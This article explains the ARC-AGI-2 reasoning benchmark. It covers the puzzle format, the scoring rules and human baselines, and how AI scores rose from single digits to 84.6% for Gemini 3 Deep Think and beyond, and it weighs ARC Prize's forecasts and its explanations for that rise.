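# Gemini 3 Deep Think's ARC-AGI-2 scores and what had been forecast

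## What ARC-AGI-2 tests and how it is scored

The ARC-AGI-2 benchmark uses visual puzzles to measure how well AI systems reason about unfamiliar problems. Each puzzle consists of a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. AI researcher François Chollet introduced the first version, now called ARC-AGI-1, in 2019 as the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. ARC Prize, a nonprofit foundation that Chollet and Mike Knoop started in 2024, released the second version on 24 March 2025, when the best AI systems scored in single digits. Less than a year later, Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version of Google's Gemini 3 model that works at length on a problem before answering, scored 84.6%.

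Many people had made forecasts about the test by then. Some forecasts were about ARC Prize's ranking of AI systems, which is open to commercial models. Others were about its yearly prize contest on the data-science site Kaggle, which doesn't allow commercial models. Both use the same kind of puzzle, but their rules differ so much that a forecast could be right about one and badly wrong about the other.

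### The puzzles

A task typically has two to five demonstration pairs, followed by one or more test inputs for which the solver must produce the output grid (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026, *ARC-AGI-2*). Grids run from a single cell to 30 by 30, in up to ten colours. The solver chooses the height and width of the answer and fills in every cell, and one wrong cell makes the whole answer wrong. The tasks require no language or factual knowledge. An understanding of counting, symmetry and connectedness is enough. The files store each grid as lists of integers from 0 to 9, so a language model can read it as text without seeing a picture.

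ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) shows task 1ae2feb7 from the public evaluation set as its lead example, and the task gives a fair idea of the difficulty. A vertical red line divides the input grid, with coloured cells to its left and empty space to its right. Ciro Santilli, who keeps public notes on ARC tasks, describes the rule as follows. In each row, the solver counts the cells of each colour to the left of the line, then draws one cell of that colour every *n* columns to the right of it, where *n* is the count, starting in the first column after the line. If a row holds several colours, the solver begins with the one furthest from the line and lets nearer colours overwrite it.

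In an invented example, a row has two blue cells, then three green ones closer to the line, and there are nine columns to fill.

1. Blue has a count of two, so blue cells go into columns 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9.
2. Green has a count of three, so green cells go into columns 1, 4 and 7.
3. Green is nearer the line and wins wherever the two collide, in columns 1 and 7.
4. The finished row reads green, empty, blue, green, blue, empty, green, empty, blue.

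These steps are easy to carry out but hard to work out, because the demonstrations contain no words and the solver must notice that a quantity on one side of the line determines the spacing on the other. A solver who gets the spacing right but the overwriting order wrong still fails the task.

### What changed from ARC-AGI-1

The older puzzles usually had one rule that fits in a sentence. *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025), a paper about a solver that trains only on the puzzle it is solving, describes one in which a green line has to reach a red one, turning whenever it hits a wall. Software can find rules this short by brute force, trying huge numbers of small programs until one reproduces all the demonstrations. The best entry in the first ARC contest, in 2020, solved only 20% of the hidden tasks, but Chollet and colleagues report that the entries together solved 49%, mostly with variations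 of this method. ARC Prize removed from ARC-AGI-2's evaluation sets every task that any 2020 entry had solved.

It then added more complex tasks, in four broad styles. Some have several rules that interact. In task 898e7135, the solver must crop the grid to a framed rectangle, rescale the coloured objects and fit each one into the hole of the same shape. Others need a chain of steps, such as placing objects whose positions each depend on the previous one. In a third style, the context determines how a rule applies. For example, the colour of the shapes' outline may determine whether they are stacked at the left or right edge. The fourth style uses symbols. In task e3721c99, small coloured rectangles with holes serve as a key, and a shape elsewhere in the grid takes the colour of the rectangle with the same number of holes.

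ARC Prize (2025) reported in its launch announcement that the reasoning models of the time could reliably find a rule when a task had only one or very few, but struggled when several applied at once. On symbol tasks, they checked for symmetry and mirroring but never treated the symbols as having meaning. The foundation designed new tasks around these weaknesses. Scores at launch were therefore very low partly because the test targeted one generation of systems, which is a reason not to treat them as a measure of how far off success was.

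ARC-AGI-2 also addressed the leakage of information about the hidden tasks. The ARC-AGI-1 contests used the same 100 hidden tasks from 2020 to 2024, and Chollet and colleagues estimate that contestants received about 10,000 scores on them. Each score reveals a little about the tasks, so over thousands of attempts a team can tune its program to them without improving it in general.

### Attempts, task sets and cost

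A solver, human or machine, gets two attempts at each test grid and receives credit if either is correct. ARC Prize allows the second attempt because some tasks are deliberately ambiguous and others may contain ambiguities it missed.

Descriptions of ARC-AGI-2 scoring differ slightly. According to *Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence v2 (ARC-AGI-2)*, ARC Prize's guide to the public files, a task counts as solved only if every test grid in it is right. Nguyen and Trinh (2026), who ran 189 tests of their own systems on hidden tasks, describe partial credit in *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*. They say the score is the average, over all tasks, of the share of test grids answered correctly. The difference is small because most tasks have just one test grid (the 120 public evaluation tasks have 172 in total).

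Each set has 120 tasks, so one task is worth about 0.8 percentage points and a score of 85% is equivalent to solving 102. Chollet and colleagues do not generally treat scores under 5%, or fewer than six tasks, as meaningful, because a system can get a few answers right through crude shortcuts or by chance. Every model they listed in May 2025 scored below that threshold. A comparison such as "fifteen times better than a year ago" is therefore unreliable if the earlier score was 3%.

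ARC Prize published 1,000 training tasks of mixed difficulty and built three evaluation sets of 120 tasks each:

- The public set is open to everyone, for developers to test their own systems.
- The semi-private set is hidden, and ARC Prize uses it to score commercial models. To do so it has to send the tasks to the companies' servers. It requires the companies to agree not to retain the data, but ARC Prize acknowledges in its testing policy that some leakage over time is possible.
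- The private set has never gone to outside companies, and it decides the final ranking of the Kaggle contest.

Chollet and colleagues matched the three sets so that average human accuracy differed by no more than one percentage point between them. In principle, a system should then score about the same on each. A much higher score on the public tasks would suggest that the system had overfit by training on those tasks or very similar ones.

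Since the launch, ARC Prize has also published a cost per task next to every score. It argues that exhaustive search would solve any such puzzle given unlimited money, so a score means little without the cost. For commercial models, it uses the retail price of the computing rather than the company's own costs.

### The leaderboard and the contest

ARC Prize's verified leaderboard ranks AI systems on the semi-private set. Under the late 2026 testing policy, the foundation chooses which systems to test, and a commercial provider needs more than $10 million in monthly revenue to qualify. The idea is that a company with that many customers has too much to lose by tuning its model to one benchmark. The models receive the task and return a grid, by default without web search or the ability to run code. Outside developers can also ask ARC Prize to verify open-source software built around a commercial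 model. ARC Prize accepts such a result only if the public and semi-private scores are within three points of each other.

A run may cost up to $10,000, or about $83 a task. ARC Prize does one run instead of averaging several, so small gaps between systems deserve some caution. Nguyen and Trinh found that scores from identical runs of one small open model had a standard deviation of 1.94 points. Large commercial models may vary more or less.

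The contest is much more restrictive. Entrants submit a program that runs on Kaggle's machines with no internet connection, which rules out any model available only through its maker's servers, including GPT, Claude and Gemini. The program has twelve hours on four Nvidia L4 graphics processors to solve the 240 tasks in the semi-private and private sets combined. In its 2025 contest rules, ARC Prize valued that computing at about $50, or about 20 cents a task, around one four-hundredth of what the leaderboard now permits. The public standings show semi-private scores during the contest. Teams have to publish their code before they learn their private score, and only the private score counts for the prizes.

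| | Verified leaderboard | Kaggle contest, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can take part | Commercial models that ARC Prize selects, and some open-source systems | Anyone whose program runs offline; prize winners must publish their code |
| Commercial models over the internet | Yes | No |
| Computing | Up to $10,000 per run | About $50 per entry |
| Tasks that decide the ranking | Semi-private set | Private set |
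| Reward for 85% | None | $700,000 Grand Prize |

The last row matters most for forecasts. In 2025 a score of 85% unlocked the Grand Prize only if an open-source program achieved it offline, on the private set, within Kaggle's limits. A leaderboard score of 85% wins no prize. A question about whether "ARC-AGI-2 will reach 85%" can have opposite answers depending on which scores its resolution criteria count.

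The meaning of "Grand Prize" has also changed, so a forecast about it needs to specify the year. ARC Prize's current *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* page for the 2026 contest lists a $150,000 bonus for the first eligible program to reach 85% on the private set. The Grand Prize, now $275,000, goes to the best written account of a solution, whether or not any program reaches 85%.

### How well people do

ARC Prize's launch table lists two human scores for ARC-AGI-2, 100% for a panel and 60% for the average participant. Both come from tests in which 407 members of the public worked through candidate tasks in 90-minute sessions. Participants were paid $115 to $150 for attending and $5 for each task they solved, which works out at $17 a task.

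The human panel's 100% results from how ARC Prize picked the tasks, and is not any one person's score. ARC Prize discarded tasks that fewer than two people had solved within two attempts. In the first screening, a task with several test grids could pass if two people had solved just one of them, but two outside testers later completed every task in the evaluation sets. The 98% for ARC-AGI-1 in the same row is the score of one person who attempted all 100 private tasks. Comparing the two figures could wrongly suggest that ARC-AGI-2 is slightly easier for people, when its makers had made it harder.

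Published figures for the average human score vary. Besides the 60%, Chollet and colleagues give 75% when they aggregate the results by task and 66% across all attempts, and the guide to the public files gives 66% for the public evaluation tasks. A LessWrong post, *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, argues that all of these are too high for the tasks on which AI systems compete. It cites a chart in the technical paper showing that an average of about 4.8 people solved each semi-private task. ARC Prize had said that about nine or ten people attempted each task. Dividing 4.8 by nine gives 53%, and dividing by ten gives 48%, so the post estimates the average at 53% or lower. It attributes the higher official averages to the easier training tasks.

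The post's author could not explain why the chart seems to cover only about 350 of the 1,000 training tasks, and invited corrections. Dividing by nine is also doubtful. Chollet and colleagues recorded 13,405 attempts at 1,848 test grids, or 7.3 per grid, and dividing the same 4.8 solvers by 7.3 gives 66%. That average includes many grids that were left out of the final sets, so it doesn't settle which divisor is right. The launch table also conflicts with the post, because according to its notes the ARC-AGI-2 scores, apparently including the 60%, are for the semi-private set. A figure between 50% and 66% seems reasonable, and the official 60% falls within that range.

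The human average probably understates what a patient person could do. Participants had a fixed time and earned money for each task they solved, so they had an incentive to skip hard ones, as the post notes. The post also suggests that some tasks may have two or three equally good answers, only one of which is counted as correct. If many tasks were ambiguous in this way, the highest achievable score would be well below 100%, and an AI system stuck near the human average might already have reached that limit. The post considers it more likely that the tasks were just tricky, in which case AI systems could score far above the average person. Deep Think's 84.6% supports this explanation, unless answers had leaked.

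## How fast the scores rose

Scores on ARC-AGI-2 stayed in single digits for more than three months after the benchmark's launch. They then reached 45.1% in November 2025 and 84.6% in February 2026. The table lists the leading scores for commercial models working alone and for refinement systems, which are software that makes such a model repeatedly propose, check and revise its answers. It also gives the cost per task where known.

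| Date | System | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 March 2025 | o3-preview-low (OpenAI) | 4% (estimate) | $200 |
| 14 May 2025 | o3, medium effort (OpenAI) | 3.0% | – |
| June 2025 | Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | 8.6% | $1.93 |
| 10 July 2025 | Grok 4 (xAI) | 15.9% | $2 to $4 |
| September 2025 | Pang's refinement system | 26.0% | $3.97 |
| September 2025 | Berman's refinement system | 29.4% | More than Pang's |
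| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 31.1% | $0.81 |
| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Deep Think, preview (Google) | 45.1% | About $73 (rough estimate) |
| By 5 December 2025 | Poetiq's refinement of Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | $31 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | 54.2% | – |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 68.8% | – |
| 12 February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think, upgraded (Google) | 84.6% | $13.62 |
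| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 95.8% | – |

### March to September 2025

The 4% at the top of the table is an estimate for a preview version of OpenAI's o3, which scored 76% on ARC-AGI-1 in late 2024. ARC Prize made the estimate from the preview's results on the ARC-AGI-1 tasks that carried over into ARC-AGI-2. The o3 that OpenAI later released to the public was weaker, and Chollet and colleagues measured it at 3.0% on 14 May. They put the brute-force program that won the 2020 contest at 1.6%, a difference of less than two tasks.

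ARC Prize tested the main commercial models again in June. Its write-up, *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner*, lists Claude Opus 4 at 8.6% and o3 at high effort at 6.5%, and describes the results as "common and complete failure". Spending more didn't reliably help. OpenAI's o3-pro cost about nine times as much per task as o3 at high effort but scored only 4.9%.

Grok 4 was the first model to reach double digits on ARC-AGI-2. Future Timeline's *Grok 4 brings ARC-AGI breakthrough closer* (2025) dates its record to 10 July, and *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* gives the score as 15.9%, nearly double that of Claude Opus 4. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August, and The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI* reports that it scored 9.9% at $0.73 a task, while Grok 4 cost $2 to $4.

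The next two records came from individual developers who built software around existing models. Kellogg (2025), in a social-media thread of 17 September, listed a system by E. Pang at 26.0%. Jeremy Berman's system, which used Grok 4, reached 29.4% at about the same time. Berman, in *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again*, explains how it handled each puzzle:

1. Grok 4 wrote 30 candidate sets of instructions in plain English for turning the input grid into the output grid.
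2. Other copies of the model applied each set to the demonstration pairs, where the right answer is known, and the software scored the results.
3. If no set worked perfectly, the model revised each of the best five after seeing which cells it had got wrong.
4. If that failed too, it combined the strongest sets into five new ones.

Pang's system did something similar with Python programs and built up a library of useful code as it went. Berman had also used Python for ARC-AGI-1, but switched to English because many ARC-AGI-2 rules were too awkward to write as code. Grok 4 scored about 16% alone, so Berman's software nearly doubled the score without changing the model.

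### The Gemini 3 results of November 2025

On 18 November, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 31.1% and a preview of Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 45.1%. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Google Gemini 3 Is the Best Model Ever* described these as two and three times the score of the nearest rival, GPT-5.1, which had 17.6% at $1.17 a task. The multiples are closer to 1.8 and 2.6. Gemini 3 Pro beat Berman's 29.4% by less than two points, but it did so with no extra software, for $0.81 a task. Deep Think scored far above both GPT-5.1 and Berman.

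Doshi (2025), in *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app*, says Deep Think uses parallel reasoning "to explore multiple hypotheses simultaneously". An ordinary reasoning model writes one chain of thought, so if it settles on a wrong rule early, it has to notice the mistake and go back. A model that follows several lines of reasoning at once can drop the bad ones. ARC Prize noted in June that some systems choose among parallel attempts by voting, but that outsiders couldn't be sure which methods each company used.

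In its year-end results, ARC Prize (2025) reported that Gemini 3 Pro used 96 reasoning tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) on one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, while Deep Think used 138,000, over 1,400 times as many. ARC Prize presented this as an example of longer reasoning than the task strictly needed, and the average difference was probably much smaller. *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025), a LessWrong post, gives ARC-AGI-1 costs of $0.493 a task for Gemini 3 Pro and "presumably" $44.26 for Deep Think. If both figures assume the same price per token, Deep Think used about 90 times as many tokens.

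Deep Think's cost on ARC-AGI-2 is less certain. Gemini 3 Pro cost 1.64 times as much per task there as on ARC-AGI-1, and applying that ratio to Deep Think's ARC-AGI-1 cost of $44.26 gives about $73. This figure is approximate because Google had not yet set a price. According to a note on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, which also covers the older tests, some costs are provisional estimates that use Gemini 3 Pro's prices until the model comes out.

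According to the same page, "preview" results are unofficial and may come from incomplete testing. That seems to be why ARC Prize, in its year-end results on 5 December, named Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 the top verified commercial model, at 37.6% and $2.20 a task, even though Deep Think's preview score was higher. A forecasting question about the best verified model could therefore have had two defensible answers that week.

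Doshi reports Google's 45.1% as a score "with code execution", meaning the model could write and run programs, which ARC Prize's default setup now rules out. A model that can run code can test a suspected rule exactly on the demonstration pairs instead of working through the grid in text, where mistakes are easy to make. Doshi gives no score without code, so it's unclear how much of the 14-point lead over Gemini 3 Pro came from running code and how much from the longer reasoning.

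The LessWrong post concluded that Google had trained its models with a major breakthrough that OpenAI and Anthropic weren't using. If Google did have such a method, its lead over OpenAI was short, because GPT-5.2 passed the preview score in December.

### From December 2025 to November 2026

ARC Prize verified that software from Poetiq, a company that builds refinement systems, raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 31% to 54%, while the cost per task rose from $0.81 to $31. According to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*, the system runs the code that the model writes, checks it and fixes errors, then combines several independent runs. Poetiq reported similar accuracy with Claude Opus 4.5, at about $60 a task.

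OpenAI's GPT-5.2 soon reached similar accuracy for far less money. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* reports that it scored 52.9% at its highest effort setting for $1.90 a task. That is about a sixteenth of what Poetiq's 54% cost per task. The more expensive GPT-5.2 Pro reached 54.2%. Poetiq then applied its software to GPT-5.2 and reported 75% for under $8 a task, but it used the public tasks, so the result doesn't belong in the table.

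Two more jumps followed in February 2026. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work on the puzzles, lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 68.8% and the upgraded Deep Think at 84.6%, for $13.62 a task. Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think* announcement says that ARC Prize verified the Deep Think score, which equals about 101.5 tasks out of 120, half a task short of 85%. The upgrade seems to have cost much less per task than the preview, so a bigger budget can't explain the rise from 45.1%.

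Later that month, the AI company Imbue (2026) reported 95% for a refinement system built on Google's newer Gemini 3.1 Pro. Imbue seems to have run this test itself, which would mean it used the public tasks. Its software prompts the model to describe the rule in words before writing code, gives it an image of its output with the wrong cells highlighted, and submits the two best distinct answers. The same approach reached only 34% with open-weight models, which anyone can download, so most of the system's strength evidently came from the underlying model.

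In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). That leaves about five of the 120 tasks unsolved.

### Measuring the pace

Deep Think's 45.1% came 239 days after ARC-AGI-2 launched, and its 84.6% came 86 days after that. The top score rose 41.1 percentage points in the first period and 39.5 in the second, so it rose 2.7 times as many percentage points per day in the second.

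A drawback of percentage points is that they count every solved task as equal progress. Going from 4% to 8% and going from 45% to 49% both mean solving about five more tasks, but the first doubles the number solved while the second raises it only slightly. Gains in points must also shrink near the top, because few tasks remain.

Log-odds correct for this. The odds of a score are the share of tasks solved divided by the share failed, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number:

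log-odds = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

If a system's ability grows steadily and the tasks vary in difficulty, its percentage score often follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at both ends and quickly in the middle. On the log-odds scale, that curve becomes roughly a straight line. For a score of 45.1%, the odds are 0.451 / 0.549 = 0.82 and the log-odds are −0.20. A score of 4% has log-odds of −3.18, and 84.6% has log-odds of 1.70.

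| Period | Days | Points gained | Points per 30 days | Log-odds gained | Log-odds per 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 March to 18 November 2025 | 239 | 41.1 | 5.2 | 2.98 | 0.37 |
| 18 November 2025 to 12 February 2026 | 86 | 39.5 | 13.8 | 1.90 | 0.66 |

By this measure, scores gained more in total during the first period and rose only 1.8 times as fast in the second. Much of the apparent acceleration in percentage points came from scores passing through the steep middle of the curve.

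The log-odds figures depend heavily on the starting score, which was an estimate in the range that Chollet and colleagues consider noise. If the true starting score was 1%, the first period's pace rises from 0.37 to 0.55 per 30 days, which removes most of the acceleration. The pace in percentage points barely changes, from 5.2 to 5.5.

Grok 4's 15.9% on 10 July is a sounder starting point because it is well outside that range. From then until 18 November, the top score rose by an average of 6.7 points, or 0.34 log-odds, per 30 days. Compared with that period, progress over the following winter was about twice as fast by both measures. The choice of dates still affects the result, because scores jumped when companies released new models, and a period that ends on a release day looks faster than one that ends the day before.

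Scores rose more slowly after February 2026, in both percentage points and log-odds, if GPT-6.2 Astra's score is the next data point. The gain from 84.6% to 95.8% took about nine months and amounts to 11.2 points, or 1.42 log-odds. Another system may have reached a similar level earlier, in which case the slowdown was smaller.

Scores on ARC-AGI-1 took much longer to rise. OpenAI's GPT models took four years to get from 0% (GPT-3, 2020) to 5% (GPT-4o, 2024). Purpose-built programs did better, but Chollet and colleagues put the best score in early 2024 at only about 34%, although language models had grown more than 10,000-fold since 2020. Then o3-preview scored 88% that December, five years after the test came out. Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose from about 4% to 84.6% in 325 days. The comparison somewhat overstates the acceleration, because reasoning models already existed when ARC-AGI-2 came out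 but not when ARC-AGI-1 did.

### The Kaggle contest

The 2025 prize contest closed on 3 November, two weeks before the Gemini 3 results, and none of its 1,455 teams came near the 85% target. The winning team, NVARC, scored 24.03% on the private set. The ARChitects came second with 16.53%, and MindsAI came third with 12.64%. NVARC trained its model on many artificial puzzles and also used test-time training, in which the model continues to train on each new puzzle's demonstrations before answering.

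Vahdati and colleagues argued that commercial models did well because of the computing power behind them, and that the low scores reached under Kaggle's limits, 16% to 24%, suggested little improvement in the ability to combine rules.

The 2026 contest weakened that argument. ARC Prize released the results on 4 December 2026, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% on the private set. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, came first with 91.25%. *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the same winner and score, and adds that Chen received the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize. Both sources are brief news reports, but the score is at least consistent with the scoring rules, since it equals 109.5 tasks out of 120.

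The contest's best score rose by 67 points in about a year. Offline programs beat Deep Think's 84.6% less than ten months after Google announced it, though on a different set of hidden tasks. Faisal also mentions a model trained from scratch with 76 million parameters, tiny by current standards, that scored 35.69% in the contest's public standings. By late 2026, a high score did not require expensive computing. The results don't show how well the programs would handle other kinds of problems, because entrants can build and train them specifically for these puzzles.

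## What Chollet and ARC Prize expected, and how they explained the rise

Chollet and ARC Prize predicted how one model, OpenAI's o3, would score on ARC-AGI-2. They also argued that AI systems would need new ideas to solve the test. In its main posts about the test, from December 2024 to December 2025, ARC Prize didn't estimate how long solving it would take.

### Predictions about o3

Chollet made the first prediction three months before ARC-AGI-2 launched, in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). He wrote that early data suggested o3 could score under 30% on the new test, even with a large computing budget, while a smart person with no training would still score over 95%. The o3 preview had just scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1 at its most expensive setting, so this would be a drop of more than 57 points.

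At launch, ARC Prize gave a narrower estimate, that o3 at high effort might reach 15% to 20% at a cost of thousands of dollars per task. Like the 4% for the cheaper setting, this figure came from reused ARC-AGI-1 tasks. Those were probably easier for o3 than the newly designed ones, so the estimate may have been too high.

The estimate was never tested directly, because the o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model with less computing power available. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports scores under 3% at low and medium effort. At high effort, the model returned answers to only 15 of the 120 tasks and got 6% of those right, or about one task. ARC Prize left that run off the leaderboard, partly because the model tended to return answers to easier tasks first. The released o3 scored far below 30%, as Chollet had expected, but so did every other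 commercial model until November.

The cost part of the estimate went out of date sooner, in July, when Grok 4 scored 15.9% for $2 to $4 a task, about a thousandth of what ARC Prize had thought o3 would need for a similar score. Chollet had written in December 2024 that performance for a given cost would probably improve dramatically over "the next few months and years". His estimate of "under 30% even at high compute" applied only to o3, and another AI system passed 30% within eleven months.

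### The claim that scale is not enough

ARC Prize's launch post included a chart titled "Scale is Not Enough". Whether later scores refuted that claim depends on what "scale" means. In The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling, ARC-3 and his path to AGI*, Chollet mainly uses it to mean pre-training ever larger models on ever more data. He cites OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which scored only about 10% on ARC-AGI-1 and 0% on ARC-AGI-2 despite its huge size.

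He explains this with two types of abstraction. The first is recognising that things look alike, which neural networks do well. The second is recognising that things follow the same rules even when they look different, which he considers necessary for planning and programming. He therefore proposed a system in which a neural network suggests promising building blocks and a search procedure assembles them into a program for each problem. He thought o3 was a step in this direction because it seemed to search for a chain of reasoning that worked as a program for each puzzle.

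ARC Prize also disagreed with people who were arguing by June 2025 that letting models think for longer would be enough to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI). After testing the main reasoning models, it wrote that their "uniformly poor results" on ARC-AGI-2 strongly suggested shared limitations, and that it could now say "very confidently" that AGI still needed new ideas.

That was a weak inference. Low scores across the board can mean that every system lacks some essential ability, but they can also mean that the systems have it and use it unreliably. Suppose a puzzle requires five correct steps and a model gets each one right independently with probability *q*. Its chance of solving the puzzle is *q*⁵:

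- If *q* is 60%, it solves 8% of puzzles.
- If *q* is 90%, it solves 59%.
- If *q* is 97%, it solves 86%.

In this invented example, steady improvement at a single step raises the score from roughly Claude Opus 4's level in June 2025 to roughly Deep Think's in February 2026, without any new idea. Real puzzles aren't this simple, but many ARC-AGI-2 tasks do chain several rules. In April, ARC Prize had described ARC-AGI-1 as the more sensitive tool for comparing the models of the time.

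ARC Prize can reply that it never meant the test to last. Chollet wrote in December 2024 that work on a third version had already begun, before the second was out. The launch post defines AGI as the point at which nobody can find tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. On this view, a good test shows researchers a weakness to fix, and the next test shows them another. The refinement systems of late 2025 also resembled what ARC Prize had asked for in June, when it said the most promising ideas combined deep learning with program synthesis (the automatic writing of programs). Berman, Pang and Poetiq all used a language model to propose solutions and software to check them.

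This defence is more convincing for those systems than for the largest gains. Google hasn't explained in detail how Deep Think went from 45.1% to 84.6%, so outsiders can't tell how much came from new ideas and how much from more of the familiar training. The claim also can't be tested if every success counts as proof of a new idea. But the narrower claim that larger pre-training runs alone wouldn't solve ARC-AGI-2 has held up. The high scores came from models that reason at length before answering, or from software and training built for the puzzles.

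### What counts as beating the test

ARC Prize had also said from the start that a high score would not be enough. According to the launch post, a system had to show both high adaptability and high efficiency. In June, ARC Prize called accuracy figures without costs "marketing, not science".

ARC Prize was less clear about how cheap a solution had to be. Its launch post gives three possible standards per task: the $17 that its human testers cost, the $2 to $5 that ARC Prize considered the true cost for people, and the contest's limit of about $0.20.

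The upgraded Deep Think cost $13.62 a task, less than the $17 for human testers, and was more accurate than the average tester. It still cost about three to seven times ARC Prize's lower estimate for people, and 68 times the contest limit. That limit was so strict that the human panel's cost was 85 times as high.

### Engineering or science?

In the year-end results of 5 December 2025, Mike Knoop, ARC Prize's other founder, gave the organization's main explanation of the rise. He argued that closing the accuracy gap was now mainly an engineering problem, while closing the efficiency gap still needed "science and ideas". At the time, the best verified system scored 54% at $31 a task, and the best contest program scored 24% at $0.20 a task.

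ARC Prize based the first half of this on a general rule. AI reasoning systems could reliably automate any field that met two conditions, with no new science:

1. The underlying model knows enough about the field.
2. The task gives a signal that shows whether an answer works.

ARC-AGI-2 meets both conditions. The public tasks supply the knowledge, and a program that fails to reproduce the demonstration pairs is certainly wrong. Knoop also expected companies to build general refinement methods into their own models, so customers would no longer need separate software. He gave no date for that or for an 85% score. The closest he came to a timetable was predicting a "steady drum beat" of AI results in general over the next 12 to 24 months.

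Chollet, Knoop, ARC Prize president Greg Kamradt and Bryan Landers repeated the claim in ARC Prize's January 2026 technical report. ARC Prize doesn't seem to have published a separate analysis when Deep Think reached 84.6% in February. Its blog index lists nothing between the December results and the announcement of ARC-AGI-3 on 25 March, though the index doesn't cover the founders' social media posts.

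The February score supported the first half of Knoop's claim. Ten weeks after he called accuracy an engineering problem, a commercial model came within half a task of 85%. This is good evidence that the remaining gap was easy to close, but weaker evidence that engineering alone closed it, because Google kept its methods private.

ARC Prize did not assume that anyone would soon close the efficiency gap. Under its 2026 contest rules, the bonus for reaching 85% would carry over to 2027 if nobody won it. Another version, apparently earlier, has the same provision even though it describes 2026 as the last year of ARC-AGI-2 as an official contest. Four teams then passed 85% within Kaggle's limits, and the best scored 91.25%. Either the necessary science arrived in under a year, or the problem required less of it than Knoop thought.

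Knowing how the winners did it would help decide between these, but the news reports give little detail. Faisal doesn't describe Chen's program, and attributes the year's progress to "symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation" in a passage that seems to be mainly about ARC-AGI-3. All the winning solutions are open source, so other researchers can examine them.

The experiments by Nguyen and Trinh give a more detailed picture of what worked under the same limits, though they may not resemble the winners' methods. One of their models, Qwen3.8-27B, scored about 42% on the semi-private set with no time limit, at $0.45 a task. Their first version for the contest hardware scored only 26.81%. They raised that to 44.03%, mostly by changing how the model used its twelve hours:

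- They cut off its reasoning at a fixed length, so that no puzzle could use up the time of the others.
- They gave every test grid one long attempt before any grid got a second.
- After each answer, they had the model write a Python program for the rule and checked it on the demonstration pairs.

This was engineering in Knoop's sense, and it recovered roughly what they had lost to the time limit. To go further they needed another model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which uses only a small part of its network for each token. They removed more than 40% of its specialised sub-networks. With the freed memory it could work on more puzzles at once, and it reached 56.67%. Better open models and careful engineering can therefore explain more than a doubling of the 2025 winning score, but not yet the other 35 points to Chen's result.

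Some researchers did pursue new ideas about efficiency. In 2025 ARC Prize gave its top paper award to the Tiny Recursive Model, a network that repeatedly revises its answer. It scored 8% on ARC-AGI-2 with 7 million parameters, far fewer than any commercial language model has. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes a program that uses no neural network and searches for the shortest set of rules that explains the demonstrations. The program solved 13.33% of the public tasks for $0.000035 each, over 5,000 times cheaper than the contest's limit.

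Combined with NVARC's 2025 winning system, the program scored 31.53% in the contest's public standings. NVARC's released model alone averaged 28.96% in Nguyen and Trinh's runs. The gain of about 2.6 points is somewhat larger than the 1.94-point standard deviation between identical runs, so chance could account for part of it. Neither approach alone came close to 85%.

Four teams passed 85% in the same year, which suggests that the gains came from engineering. It seems more likely that they all benefited from better open models than that each made a separate scientific breakthrough, although one good idea could also have spread among them. ARC Prize might still object that the $50 limit covers only the final run. The launch post says intelligence includes how efficiently a system acquires a skill, as well as how efficiently it uses it. NVARC trained its 2025 model on 3.26 million samples beforehand,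 which the contest rules didn't count toward the limit, whereas the human testers needed no such training. By that stricter standard, the contest result doesn't show that the efficiency gap has closed.

### The colour codes

In his December post, Knoop also raised the possibility that training on ARC puzzles had inflated the scores. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning included the phrase "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid." ARC's displays use these colours for 3 and 6, but the prompt contained only grids of numbers and never mentioned ARC or colours. Someone who knew the ten colours but not their codes would have a 1 in 90 chance of guessing both correctly. ARC Prize concluded that ARC data was well represented in the model's training, enough for it to recognise the format from the numbers alone.

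This doesn't show that Google had seen the hidden tasks. The colour codes are public, and a model could learn them from the training tasks or from the many programs people have published for solving them. Knowing that 3 is green also doesn't reveal the rule of a new puzzle.

ARC Prize was worried about a less direct form of overfitting. A model that only memorises the public tasks will fail on hidden ones, but a reasoning model that has seen many ARC puzzles can learn what kinds of rules their designers like and adapt that knowledge to hidden puzzles of the same kind. Comparing public and hidden scores won't detect this, because ARC Prize matched the sets closely enough that the advantage should be equal on all of them. ARC Prize believed this was happening, but couldn't tell whether companies were doing it deliberately or how much it raised the scores.

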